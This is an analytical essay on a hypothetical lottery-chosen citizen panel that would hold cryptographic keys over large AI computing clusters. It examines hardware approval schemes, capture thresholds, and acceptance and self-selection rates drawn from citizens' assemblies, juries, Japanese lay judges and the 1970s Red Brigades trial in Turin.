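# Refusal, self-selection and infiltration when citizens are drawn by lot to hold keys over AI computing power

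## What a citizen panel with keys over AI computing power would be

A citizen keyholder panel would be a small group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who jointly hold cryptographic keys to the largest AI computing clusters. A company that wanted to train a very large AI system on such a cluster would first need enough panel members to approve the job with their keys, probably alongside other parties such as governments or regulators. No such panel exists, and no one has built the hardware it would need.

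A citizen panel with keys over AI computing power would combine two ideas that have mostly developed separately. Engineers and policy researchers have sketched AI chips that would run large jobs only with the consent of several independent parties. Political theorists have long defended sortition, the choosing of people for a public task by lottery, and governments now use it to fill citizens' assemblies, which deliberate on a question and make recommendations. Most people invited to an assembly decline or never reply, so the seats go to the small and unusual minority who accept. An advisory assembly can tolerate some imbalance because a government still decides what to do with the advice. A keyholder is a person whose cryptographic approval counts towards permitting or stopping a use of AI computing power. Keyholders decide directly, so anyone who wants that power has a reason to try to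 get on to the panel.

### Why computing power is a point of control

Developers train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, on very large numbers of specialised chips working together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make this computing power, or "compute", easier to regulate than the other ingredients of an AI system. Compute is detectable, because a big training run needs a building full of hardware and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a supplier can decline to sell. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and the arithmetic operations they perform. Its supply is also concentrated, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

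A handful of governments could require new features in nearly every advanced chip, because the chip industry is so concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of the field, counts fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make chips at the finer scales, with the Taiwanese company TSMC dominant at the leading edge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with nuclear technology. Many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

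Some laws already base rules on the amount of compute used. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although Ansari points out that regulators depend on the figures developers report. Keys would be a much stronger control, because developers would need permission before running the computation.

The keys would also leave gaps. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, and a developer can use a large model to train a smaller one that falls below any legal limit. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines scattered across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that such training is hard to hide from a registry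 that tracks most of the world's chips, because it takes more chips in total. An evader could still supplement registered chips with older, unregistered ones. Keys over training also wouldn't control models whose files are already public. At best, a panel would control the largest jobs on the newest hardware.

### How approval by several parties would work

The mechanism relies on digital signatures, which are short pieces of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any person or chip can check. A developer would submit a description of the planned job, and each keyholder would examine it and decide whether to sign. The chips would check the signatures against a list of recognised keys and start the job only if enough of them were valid.

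Belfield calls this multiparty control and places it in a proposed treaty among the states that produce advanced chips. The chips for a frontier training run would start only after all parties had approved that workload, which Belfield describes as "akin to distributing a veto". Ansari likens it to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a blunter scheme. According to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*, every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed three signatures a week from major international bodies, one of them non-military. The same signatures would serve for every device in the world, so nobody could keep one machine running without keeping all of them running. Buterin wants to make it possible to cut the world's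 available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Signatories could decide only whether all of this hardware kept working for another week, not whether a particular company or training run could continue.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more adaptable design, called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround each AI chip and a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could require a licence for general use, only for certain classes of job, or for one specific training run. The licence might need signatures from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them, or all of them. To limit the signers' power, the design could also allow a basic range of safe or small-scale computing without a licence.

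Petrie and colleagues also explain why such a system has to grant permission that expires. The owner of a chip controls what information reaches it, and so could block an order to stop but could not forge a renewal. This is awkward for a panel of citizens, because silence counts as a no. A member who is ill, has lost the key or has quietly given up the job affects the count in the same way as one who objects.

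### How far the hardware is from ready

Ansari grades 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty approval of training runs gets the lowest grade, which covers concepts with no clear route to implementation, and it has no prototype. Open questions include how to manage the keys, how much delay the approvals would add, what should happen when a signatory does not respond, and who should choose the signatories. A lottery is one possible answer to the last question, which better engineering would not settle.

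Some components are further along. One published design spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which stops an essential function unless it finds a valid licence. Ten thousand blocks would occupy less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari rates the blocks as needing research and development, and doubts that they could stay so small once designers added protection against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely. The total is five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work, which may not have begun. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post on hardware security, reports no active flexHEG projects and attributes the apparent stall to weak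 incentives, because the work costs a lot and brings in little revenue.

Security features that customers will pay for have moved faster. Confidential computing encrypts data so that even the operator of a machine cannot read it. Ansari considered it a central limitation that this did not yet work across several AI chips at once. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises it for a full rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat describes as encrypting the links among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. A frontier training run would still span a great many racks. The feature protects a customer's secrets and requires no outsider's approval, but it supplies one ingredient of a key system, because a distant party can verify what the hardware is and whether anyone has altered it.

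### Proposals for citizens in AI governance

People who want randomly chosen citizens involved in AI have generally proposed tasks other than holding keys. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for the approach and placed it in a worldwide tradition of public participation that includes New England town meetings and Brazilian participatory budgeting. In August 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, set out a three-tier plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*: a quick worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, then live online deliberation among people, then national and local citizens' assemblies that feed a global one. The resulting document would not be legally binding, but Landemore expects it to gain weight over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

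AI companies have already tried parts of this. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Landemore complains that such exercises did not become routine. Anthropic wrote its 2026 "constitution", the document that sets out the values its models should follow, with a small internal team and a few outside experts.

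In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council that would give citizens firmer power over such documents. After a three-month briefing on AI, 100 randomly selected Americans would serve two-year terms. They would select three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. A company could refuse to train its models to follow one of the three, but it would then lose federal contracts.

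In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that companies and governments would mostly prefer a shared slowdown to a race but cannot trust their rivals to slow down too. They think reassurance takes both technical verification and a witness whom every side finds credible, and they propose a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments for that role. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants assemblies built into international AI governance. All of these plans would have citizens advise, choose among documents or vouch for what others do. Holding a key to a computing cluster is a different job, which a body filled by lot may or may not do well.

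Citizen panels suit some tasks better than others. How much risk a society should accept from AI, and in return for what, is a question of values that a cross-section of the public can consider without rushing. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did comparable work when it turned a long-term emissions target into concrete measures and weighed who should carry the burden. Reviewing afterwards whether a company or an agency behaved acceptably is also a question of values. Panels are less suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information too dangerous to share widely. Emergency decisions fall somewhere between. The public has a claim to set limits on them, but there is no time to convene anyone once an emergency has started, so an assembly would do better to set the limits beforehand and leave officials to act within them.

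Judged this way, the case for citizen keyholders depends heavily on what the keys are for. A panel would have time to deliberate over a planned training run. Belfield wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each, and that the most capable systems took months to train. Even at several times that rate, a panel could spend weeks on each request. With the weekly signature that Buterin proposes, keyholders would perform a formality for most of the year and then, in a crisis, have to make a fast technical judgement with no particular preparation. A panel that rules on individual large jobs in advance is more plausible, and the example below assumes one.

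### The two-stage lottery

*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes how organisers of citizens' assemblies usually choose members through two lotteries. They first post invitations to a large number of randomly chosen people. (In Germany, they draw a sample of municipalities and then invite residents within them.) They then draw the members at random from the people who said yes.

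The invited people who say yes form the pool, and the people drawn from it form the panel. The acceptance rate is the share of invited people who agree to enter the pool. Everyone else invited counts as refusing, including the many who never open the letter. Both the invitations and the panel seats are assigned at random, but in between, each invited person decides whether to take part. Retired people may find it easier to say yes than parents of small children, and people with strong opinions on the topic may be keener than people with none. The resulting difference between the pool and the population is self-selection. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes pools as usually "highly self-selected on important demographic and ideological dimensions".

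To correct for this, organisers set quotas for the second draw. Each quota sets a minimum and maximum number of panel members from a given group. For example, a panel of 12 might need five to seven women and at least two people under 30. The draw then picks at random among the combinations of volunteers that satisfy every quota. This restores balance on traits that organisers ask about and can use, such as age, sex or region. It does not directly balance unrecorded traits, which would include a determination to obtain a key.

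### Thresholds, capture and the running example

Suppose a country with 50 million adults sets up a panel of 12 keyholders. The organisers post 30,000 invitations and 4% of recipients accept, which is within the range seen in real assemblies. The second lottery then fills the 12 seats from this pool of 1,200. An adult has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of being invited, and a member of the pool has, on average, a 1 in 100 chance of getting a seat. If 4% of all adults would accept, the panel in effect comes from 2 million willing people, and the other 48 million have no chance of serving.

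The threshold is the number of keys needed to approve an action, which here is 9 of 12. A group whose members vote together could take control of such a panel in two ways. In authorising capture, the group holds enough seats to approve an action alone, which takes nine. In blocking capture, it holds enough seats to prevent approval, which takes only four, because the other eight members cannot reach the threshold.

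On a panel of *n* seats with a threshold of *k* keys, a group needs *k* seats to force a job through (authorising capture) and *n* − *k* + 1 seats to stop one (blocking capture). The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, or 13 in the example, so raising the threshold by one key means a group needs one more seat to force a job through and one fewer to stop it. With a threshold of 7, a group would need seven seats to approve a job and six to block it. If approval had to be unanimous, as among the parties in Belfield's scheme, a single member could block every job.

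| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Adult population | 50,000,000 |
| Invitations | 30,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 4% |
| Pool | 1,200 |
| Seats on the panel, one key each | 12 |
| Threshold for approval | 9 keys |
| Seats needed for authorising capture | 9 |
| Seats needed for blocking capture | 4 |

The harm that either kind of capture could do depends on who else holds keys. If a government regulator and an international body must also sign, a group with nine seats on the panel could not start a training run without them, but a group with four seats could still stop one. If the panel's approval were enough by itself, a group with nine seats could start a run. The odds that a group of a given size gets four or nine seats depend on its share of the pool, which depends in turn on how many of the other people invited refuse.

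## Estimating how many people will refuse

The designer of a keyholder panel has to guess how many people will accept before sending any invitations. In the running example, 4% accept, so 30,000 invitations produce a pool of 1,200. If only 1% accepted, the pool would be 300, and ten people determined to get a key would make up 3.3% of it instead of 0.8%.

The estimate has to start from existing kinds of civic service. Citizens' assemblies are the closest match in form, but their members only give advice and face little risk. Juries and lay courts make binding decisions, although the law obliges people to serve. At one trial in Turin in the 1970s, citizens called to serve had good reason to think they might be killed for accepting.

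### What counts as saying yes

Recruitment usually takes several steps, and people drop out at each one. For the UK's 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, organisers contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 said they were interested in principle and 1,155 then agreed to enter the pool. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, point out that the acceptance rate could be 55% or 23%, depending on which step the organisers report.

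Only the 23% is useful to a designer, because it counts the people who entered the pool. More than half of those who liked the idea dropped out when they had to commit. A designer who relied on the 55% and sent out 30,000 invitations would plan for 16,500 volunteers but get 6,900 if people behaved as they did in 2017.

The acceptance rate also depends on how organisers count the people invited. Suppose they post 30,000 letters, 3,000 of them never arrive, and 1,200 people accept. The rate is 4% of the letters posted but 4.4% of the letters delivered. If each letter invites any adult at the address to apply, and the average household has two adults, the rate is 2% of the 60,000 people invited. Organisers who recruit through a polling company can expect a higher rate than those who write to random addresses, because the company's members have already agreed to answer surveys. A designer who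 borrows a rate from another project should check how its organisers counted.

### Why the published figures disagree

The best collection of acceptance rates is a crowdsourced dataset kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It covers "minipublics", meaning citizens' assemblies and smaller bodies of the same kind, such as citizens' juries. Spada and Peixoto consulted it in July 2024 and found 343 usable acceptance rates, with a median of 4%. Nine in ten were below 11%, and only four of the 343 were above 40%.

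About half of the acceptance rates are missing from the dataset. Spada and Peixoto excluded one entry of 367%, which is impossible, and 26 entries of 0%, which can't be right for any assembly that met. They also question how comparable the remaining rates are, because organisers collect and report different things. Nobody has shown that organisers are less inclined to publish low rates, but if they are, the true median is below 4%.

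An article in The Conversation gives a much higher figure, an average of 15% across all countries and all forms of assembly. The rates range from 4% for the larger and more onerous assemblies to 30% in a couple of exceptional cases. Part of the gap could come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high rates raise the average but have little effect on the median.

That cannot be the whole explanation. If every rate in the OECD cases were as high as Spada and Peixoto's summary allows, half the cases would be at 4%, the next 40% at 11%, four cases at 100%, and the remaining 30 or so at 40%. The average would then be about 11%. The real average must be lower, so the 15% must come from a different set of cases or a different way of counting.

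The Conversation credits its figures to a 2017 study in the *European Journal of Political Research*. The political scientist Vincent Jacquet published a study of refusals in that journal that year, but a blog post about it, Equality by Lot's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, lists quite different rates: 1% for America Speaks, 3% in Belgium, 5.7% in Ontario, 6.2% in the Netherlands, 7.4% in British Columbia and 20% for Deliberative Polls. If both accounts describe the same study, at least one is wrong. The blog's six figures average about 7% and fit the OECD data reasonably well. The 15% figure doesn't, so a designer should give it little weight.

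Some of the remaining variation is related to how much work is involved. Citizens' assemblies that meet many times sometimes get less than 5%, according to Spada and Peixoto, while events that last a weekend often do better. A keyholder's term would last months at least, so the post is among the more demanding cases.

The OECD figures give little support to the view, held by some organisers and scholars, that acceptance rates will rise as assemblies become a regular part of government. Those who expect a rise point to Ireland and Belgium, where they say more than 10% of people now accept, but the Belgian assembly in the dataset had a rate of 3%, and the two Irish ones had 10% and 7.5%. Rates reached 44% in Georgia and 17.5% in the Italian city of Bologna, though both countries had almost no previous experience of citizens' assemblies. Novelty may attract people as much as familiarity does,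 or the organisers in Georgia and Bologna may have counted differently. Either way, a designer has no strong reason to expect a keyholder panel to find volunteers more easily once it is well established.

### Which reasons for refusing would grow stronger

Few researchers have asked people why they refuse, and Jacquet is one of them. Spada and Peixoto list the six reasons that Jacquet identified:

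- concentration on the private sphere
- internal political inefficacy
- avoidance of public meetings
- scheduling conflicts
- political alienation
- a belief that minipublics have no impact on the political system.

Internal political inefficacy is a person's sense of not being competent to take part in politics. A keyholder post would probably strengthen this reason for refusing more than any other on the list. Members of a climate assembly can draw on their experience of heating a home or driving to work, but a keyholder would have very little everyday experience to help them judge a request to train an AI system. The keyholder's decision would also take effect, and some people who would happily give advice will not want that responsibility.

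Scheduling conflicts would also get worse, though how much would depend on the design. A panel that rules on a few planned training runs a year could schedule its meetings in advance, but a keyholder under a scheme like Buterin's could never be unreachable for long. People who put family, work and friends first would object to a long term of office for similar reasons, and would object more strongly if the post brought security checks or unwelcome attention into their homes.

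Two of the reasons could lead to either more or fewer refusals. A person who dislikes public meetings may find a panel of 12 easier than a hall of 100, or may feel more exposed on it. People who distrust the political system as a whole might welcome a body that politicians do not control, or might assume that companies and governments had already settled the matter and wanted citizens only for appearances.

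Only the sixth reason, lack of impact, would clearly weaken. Members of an advisory assembly can suspect that the government will shelve their report, but a training run could not start without the panel's keys. Spada and Peixoto agree that impact and meaningfulness matter in getting people to take part, but they warn that making a body permanent does not reliably give it more impact. Serving would become less attractive if several other parties also had to sign, or if the panel approved nearly everything it reviewed.

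Three of the six reasons would therefore grow stronger and one weaker. A designer can't estimate a refusal rate from this without knowing how many people refuse for each reason, but it suggests some caution about assuming that real power will attract many volunteers. Jacquet's list also omits fear, which is unsurprising for bodies that only give advice.

### Service that is compulsory on paper

Courts that choose citizens at random usually make service a legal duty, but many people still do not serve. Since 2009 Japan has had lay judges, citizens chosen by lot who sit with professional judges in trials for serious crimes such as murder, arson and robbery causing injury. The Courts of Japan's *裁判員裁判の実施状況について*, a statistical report on these trials, lets readers follow the candidates from the first draw to the courtroom.

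In 2025, according to preliminary figures, the courts selected 97,958 candidates. They excused or removed 30,423 of them after an initial survey and another 35,342 after a questionnaire about a particular trial date. They asked the remaining 32,193 to come to court, and 21,598 came. The courts chose 4,685 lay judges and 1,590 alternates from those who came. The people who came made up 22% of the original candidates, down from 40% in 2009.

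This fall reflects two rates. The excusal rate is the share of all selected candidates whom the courts excused. The attendance rate is the share of those still expected to come who did.

| Year | Excusal rate | Attendance rate | Attended, as a share of all selected | Average length of trial (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 53.1% | 83.9% | 40.3% | 3.7 |
| 2011 | 59.1% | 78.3% | 33.5% | 6.2 |
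| 2013 | 63.3% | 74.0% | 28.5% | 8.1 |
| 2015 | 64.9% | 67.5% | 24.5% | 9.4 |
| 2017 | 66.0% | 63.9% | 22.6% | 10.6 |
| 2019 | 66.7% | 68.6% | 23.5% | 10.5 |
| 2021 | 66.9% | 71.5% | 24.4% | 13.8 |
| 2023 | 66.9% | 68.6% | 23.5% | 14.9 |
| 2025 | 67.6% | 67.1% | 22.0% | 15.2 |

The excusal rate has probably risen by more than the table suggests, because in 2009 and 2010 the courts also counted as excused people they had disqualified or whom their letters had not reached, and later stopped doing so. The attendance rate slightly understates candidates' willingness because it includes some who never received the summons.

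The Courts of Japan give no reasons for the trend. Longer trials are an obvious possible explanation, but they fit the early years better than the later ones. Between 2009 and 2013 the average trial more than doubled in length and the excusal rate rose by ten percentage points. By 2025 trials had nearly doubled in length again, but the excusal rate had risen by only four more points. Attendance fits even less well, because it recovered between 2017 and 2021 while trials kept getting longer. The lengths also overstate the burden, because they run from the first hearing to the verdict and include weekends and other days when the court did not sit. The average number of hearings grew less, from 3.3 to 5.3.

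Other possible explanations are that interest in a new institution wore off, or that the courts became more willing to accept excuses, which would raise the excusal rate even if candidates were as willing to serve as before. The courts kept their benches full by selecting more candidates, up from 84 per defendant judged in 2010 to 122 in 2025.

American courts have similar trouble. Oregon's state courts summoned more than 578,000 people for jury service in 2025. According to KTVZ's *Half of Oregonians don’t answer jury duty call* (2025), nearly 26% did not respond and about 25% asked to be excused. The number asking to be excused has grown by about 16% a year since 2017, which would mean it has more than tripled. Oregon pays jurors $10 a day for the first two days and $25 a day after that, and does not require employers to pay wages during jury service. Chief Justice Meagan Flynn says many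 people cannot afford the time off work, live too far from a courthouse or have nobody to look after their children. A state task force on the problem is due to report on 15 December 2026.

About half of the people summoned in Oregon neither ignored the summons nor asked to be let off. Japan's 22% is not directly comparable because it counts people who came to court, but both figures are far above the 4% typical of voluntary assemblies. They are best read as a rough ceiling for a voluntary post, because jurors and lay judges have a legal duty to serve and most serve for days rather than months. An estimate of 20% or more for an optional keyholder post would need special evidence. Whether to compel people to hold keys is a separate choice.

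### The Red Brigades trial in Turin

The Red Brigades were a left-wing terrorist group that fought the Italian state in the 1970s. In May 1976, 46 people, including the group's founders, went on trial in Turin before a court that needed six lay judges. The historian Hof's *Der Prozess gegen den „historischen Kern" der Brigate Rosse in Turin* describes how the defendants rejected the court's authority and threatened to kill any lawyer who agreed to defend them. In June, the Red Brigades shot dead Francesco Coco, the chief prosecutor of Genoa. Time's *A tumultuous trial ends and the killing continues* described an "atmosphere of fear and intimidation" unmatched in any recent Italian trial.

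The court could not find enough lawyers or lay judges, and postponed the trial until 3 May 1977. On 28 April, the Red Brigades murdered Fulvio Croce, the president of the Turin bar, who had been looking for a legal way to let the trial continue. Many of the citizens called as lay judges reported sick, and only four were willing to serve.

The presiding judge, Guido Barbaro, postponed the trial indefinitely and spoke of a "defeat of the State". That month, Crollalanza, Abbadessa and colleagues (1977) quoted the phrase in a Senate bill, *Modifica della competenza della Corte d'assise*, which proposed leaving all trials of subversive organisations to professional judges. Parliament kept the lay judges, and opponents of abolishing them argued that the constitution gave the people a part in administering justice.

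When the trial reopened on 9 March 1978, 14 citizens were present. Hof describes several changes in the ten months before it reopened. Trade unions and the Communist Party held public meetings, handed out leaflets and appealed to civic duty. More than 150,000 people signed a petition for the trial to go ahead. Public opinion also hardened against terrorism, especially after Carlo Casalegno, deputy editor of the Turin newspaper *La Stampa*, was murdered in November 1977. In February 1978 the government issued a decree that increased the number of names drawn, let deputies replace lay judges who failed to appear, and raised lay judges' pay. After the 14 came forward, the magazine *L'Espresso* praised them at length but left out their names so that the terrorists could not find them.

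Hof does not say how many people the court called in 1977, so an acceptance rate cannot be calculated from the four citizens who were willing. For 1978, a rough estimate is possible. Papa (2017), in *Il processo alle Brigate Rosse*, a history by one of the defence lawyers, counts 134 lay judges who dropped out before the court was complete. Six lay judges and three alternates then took their places. If the court called only those 134 and Hof's 14, about 9.5% accepted. If the nine who took their places are counted instead of Hof's 14, the rate is 6.3%.

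The lawyers had a professional duty to help but did no better. Papa records that 19 agreed to act, 55 withdrew and 210 asked in advance to be excused. If no lawyer appears in more than one group, 6.7% accepted.

Adelaide Aglietta, a Turin politician who became secretary of the Radical Party, was one of the citizens who accepted. The Radicals were a small party that campaigned for prisoners' rights, among other causes, and had opposed the February decree in parliament. Rissone (2013) writes that the court drew Aglietta's name after almost 100 others had refused, and that she allowed the jury to form by accepting despite death threats. Almost 100 refusals is compatible with Papa's 134 if people continued to refuse after her name came up. This is only one case, but Aglietta was a committed political activist who accepted when nearly everyone else refused.

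The campaign and the higher pay may have made people braver, but the numbers do not prove it. Drawing more names would have produced more willing citizens even at the same acceptance rate, and nobody can tell whether that rate rose without knowing how many people were called in 1977. The lawyers' change of heart is some evidence that feelings had changed. Hof attributes it to the escalating violence and says that the lawyers took part for moral reasons. The pay rise does not explain their change of heart, because it was for lay judges.

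The court delivered its verdicts on 23 June 1978, although the Red Brigades had kidnapped and murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro during the trial.

Keyholders could hold up a project worth billions of dollars, or one that an army badly wanted, so some people might try to frighten them even though they would not be trying terrorists. In 1977 the Red Brigades emptied the lay bench through threats and the murders of a prosecutor and a lawyer, without attacking any lay judges. After an attack on anyone connected with the panel, the designer would therefore have to estimate the acceptance rate again, because the rate from a quiet year would be a poor guide.

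### Low, middle and high estimates for a keyholder panel

The estimates that follow are judgements, because nobody has measured how many people would accept a key. Someone else could reasonably choose different numbers from the same evidence.

The middle estimate is a 4% acceptance rate, which is the median of the OECD cases and the rate in the running example. It assumes a paid, part-time post lasting about a year, with members' names kept out of the press and no known threats against them. The work would be longer and more technical than in a typical assembly, which should put people off, but the pay and the real power should attract them. No good evidence shows which effect is larger. Jacquet's list suggests more refusals, so 4% may be slightly too high.

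The low estimate is that 1% will accept, for a panel whose members serve for years, receive little pay or have reason to be afraid. Some ordinary public events, such as America Speaks, have had acceptance rates this low. The Turin trial allows a crude check. About 6% to 10% accepted there under a legal duty, compared with 22% who come to court in Japan and roughly half who respond without asking to be excused in Oregon. On these figures, danger cut the rate to between an eighth and a half of what it would otherwise have been. Applying the same reduction to 4% gives between 0.5% and 2%. The comparison crosses three countries and almost 50 years, so it supports only the order of magnitude.

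The high estimate for acceptance is 10%. Reaching it would require a short term, good pay, a trusted organiser and widespread belief that the panel mattered. One of the Irish assemblies reached this rate, and about nine in ten of the OECD cases fell below 11%. The 44% in Georgia shows that much higher rates can occur, but it is one of the four highest figures among 343, so a designer should not plan on matching it.

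| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (judgement) | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Pool from 30,000 invitations | 300 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Average chance of a seat for a member of the pool | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 250 |
| Invitations needed for a pool of 1,200 | 120,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| Adults who would accept, out of 50 million | 500,000 | 2 million | 5 million |

A pilot would narrow this range cheaply. If organisers sent 2,000 real invitations and the true rate were 4%, they would expect about 80 acceptances. Allowing for chance, the measured rate would usually fall between 3.1% and 4.9%, which is precise enough to rule out 1% or 10%. The letters would have to describe the post, including its length, pay and risks. The organisers would also have to count only people who agreed to enter the pool. Even a careful pilot could not predict how people would respond after a scandal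 or a murder.

Organisers should plan for the low estimate of acceptance, because having too few volunteers is worse than paying to post too many letters. If they send 120,000 invitations and 4% accept, they have 4,800 volunteers and a larger postage bill. If they send 30,000 and 1% accept, they have 300 volunteers, which may not be enough to fill the quotas. They could also post the letters in random batches and stop when the pool is large enough. Further batches would enlarge the pool without making it more typical of the country, since the same kinds of people would keep refusing.

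## Finding out who is left among the volunteers

The 1,200 volunteers in the running example may differ from the rest of the country in demographic traits such as age and education, which organisers can check against official statistics. They may also hold different opinions, which organisers can learn only by asking. Organisers seldom measure self-confidence or a desire for power, although these traits may attract people to a post with a key.

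### When refusal distorts a pool

A low acceptance rate does not by itself change the balance of opinion among the volunteers. Suppose 60% of adults would approve a particular training run and 40% would reject it. The 30,000 invitations reach about 18,000 supporters and 12,000 opponents. If 4% of each group accept, the pool has 720 supporters and 480 opponents, which is also 60% to 40%. If only 1% of each group accept, the pool shrinks to 180 supporters and 120 opponents, but the proportions stay the same.

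Now suppose 2% of supporters and 7% of opponents accept. The pool has 360 supporters and 840 opponents. It still contains 1,200 people and the overall acceptance rate is still 4%, but opponents are now the majority.

According to Spada and Peixoto, refusal biases a body if people's reasons for refusing correlate with preferences that bear on its decisions. A nurse who refuses because of night shifts distorts the pool only if people who work nights would judge AI projects differently from everyone else. A low acceptance rate leaves more room for this bias, but the designer can't tell from the rate whether it has occurred and has to find out about the volunteers themselves.

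### Age, education and other traits on record

Education is the most consistent demographic difference between people who volunteer and people who don't. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied the volunteer pool for Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households containing about 60,000 eligible people, and about 1,700 of those people (2.9%) entered the pool. Highly educated people were the most over-represented, followed by older people, city-dwellers, men and members of ethnic minorities.

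Quotas in the final draw reduce such gaps but do not always close them. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which opened in 2019, had a quota for education, yet about 41% of members at the first session had left school without the baccalauréat, compared with 50% of the population (Fabre, Apouey and colleagues, 2021, *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*). *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that in Lisbon, where organisers did not balance the final selection, members had more formal education than the city's residents and more often held white-collar jobs.

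A demographic check is only as reliable as the population figures it uses. At Luxembourg's climate assembly in 2022, about 40% of members had spent at least four years at university. The share in the whole population was 39% according to the polling company that recruited them, which would make the assembly nearly representative, but 30% according to OECD statistics, which would make graduates clearly over-represented. Designers should choose the benchmark before seeing the pool, so that they aren't tempted to pick the more flattering one.

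### Estimating each volunteer's chance of having accepted

Organisers know almost nothing about the people who never reply, but they know enough about the volunteers to estimate each group's acceptance rate by comparing them with the national population. If graduates are 30% of adults but 50% of the 1,200 volunteers, then about 9,000 of the 30,000 invitations went to graduates and 600 of them accepted, a rate of 6.7%. The other 21,000 invitations also produced 600 volunteers, a rate of 2.9%.

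This is harder with many traits at once, because a pool of 1,200 may contain only one or two people with a particular combination of age, region, education and so on. Flanigan and colleagues deal with the problem by assuming a simple model of how people decide. Everyone starts with the same baseline chance of accepting, and each trait multiplies that chance by a factor between 0 and 1:

chance of accepting = baseline × factor for age × factor for education × factor for region, and so on

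A factor of 0.5 for an age group means that half of its members who would otherwise have accepted refuse for some reason connected with their age. For Climate Assembly UK, the estimated baseline chance of accepting was 8.8%. If a person had a factor of 0.5 for age and 0.6 for education (both invented for illustration), and no other trait made a difference, their chance of accepting would be 8.8% × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 2.6%.

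To find the real factors, Flanigan and colleagues compared the pool with 1,915 UK respondents to the 2016 European Social Survey. Those respondents include both likely volunteers and likely refusers, and nobody knows which are which. Statisticians call such a comparison group "contaminated controls" and have methods that allow for the mixture. The researchers then used a computer to search for the factors that best account for both groups, given that 2.9% of those invited accepted. The lowest estimated chance of accepting for anyone in the UK pool was 0.78%, about a quarter of the average.

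Flanigan and colleagues tested the result by applying their factors to the survey respondents to predict the makeup of the volunteer pool. The prediction closely matched the real pool on every trait. However, they had fitted the factors to that same pool, so the match supports their arithmetic more than their model.

The main weakness for a keyholder panel is that the estimates depend only on recorded traits, so they can show that a pool has too few school-leavers but can't identify a fanatic. Two women of the same age, education, ethnicity and region get the same estimate, even if one is mildly curious about AI and the other has waited years for a chance to stop it. If they belong to a group that rarely volunteers, both will look like reluctant people who happened to say yes.

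### Comparing opinions before deliberation

The clearest evidence that opinions affect who volunteers also comes from Climate Assembly UK. Organisers asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change, and only four said they were "not at all concerned". Flanigan and colleagues calculated that this group's proportional share of the 110 seats would have been 6.5, which implies that about 6% of the public held that view. At that rate, around 3,500 of the 60,000 people invited would have held it, which would mean that about one in 900 of them accepted, compared with one in 35 of everyone invited.

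The population figure came from the 2016 survey and the pool formed about four years later, so a change in public opinion could explain part of the gap. Such a change is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the group's share of the pool was only about one twenty-fifth of its share of the public.

Luxembourg's climate assembly allows a broader comparison. For their *Evaluation report of the 2022 Luxembourg Climate Citizens' Assembly*, Paulis, Kies and Verhasselt (2024) surveyed members before their first working weekend and put similar questions to a sample of the public the following month. They received answers from 81 of the 100 members and 3,025 other people.

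| | Members | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chose climate change as one of the two most important issues | 86.6% | 34.9% |
| Found politics very interesting | 43% | 24% |
| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
| Average position from 0 (left) to 10 (right) | 3.8 | 4.4 |

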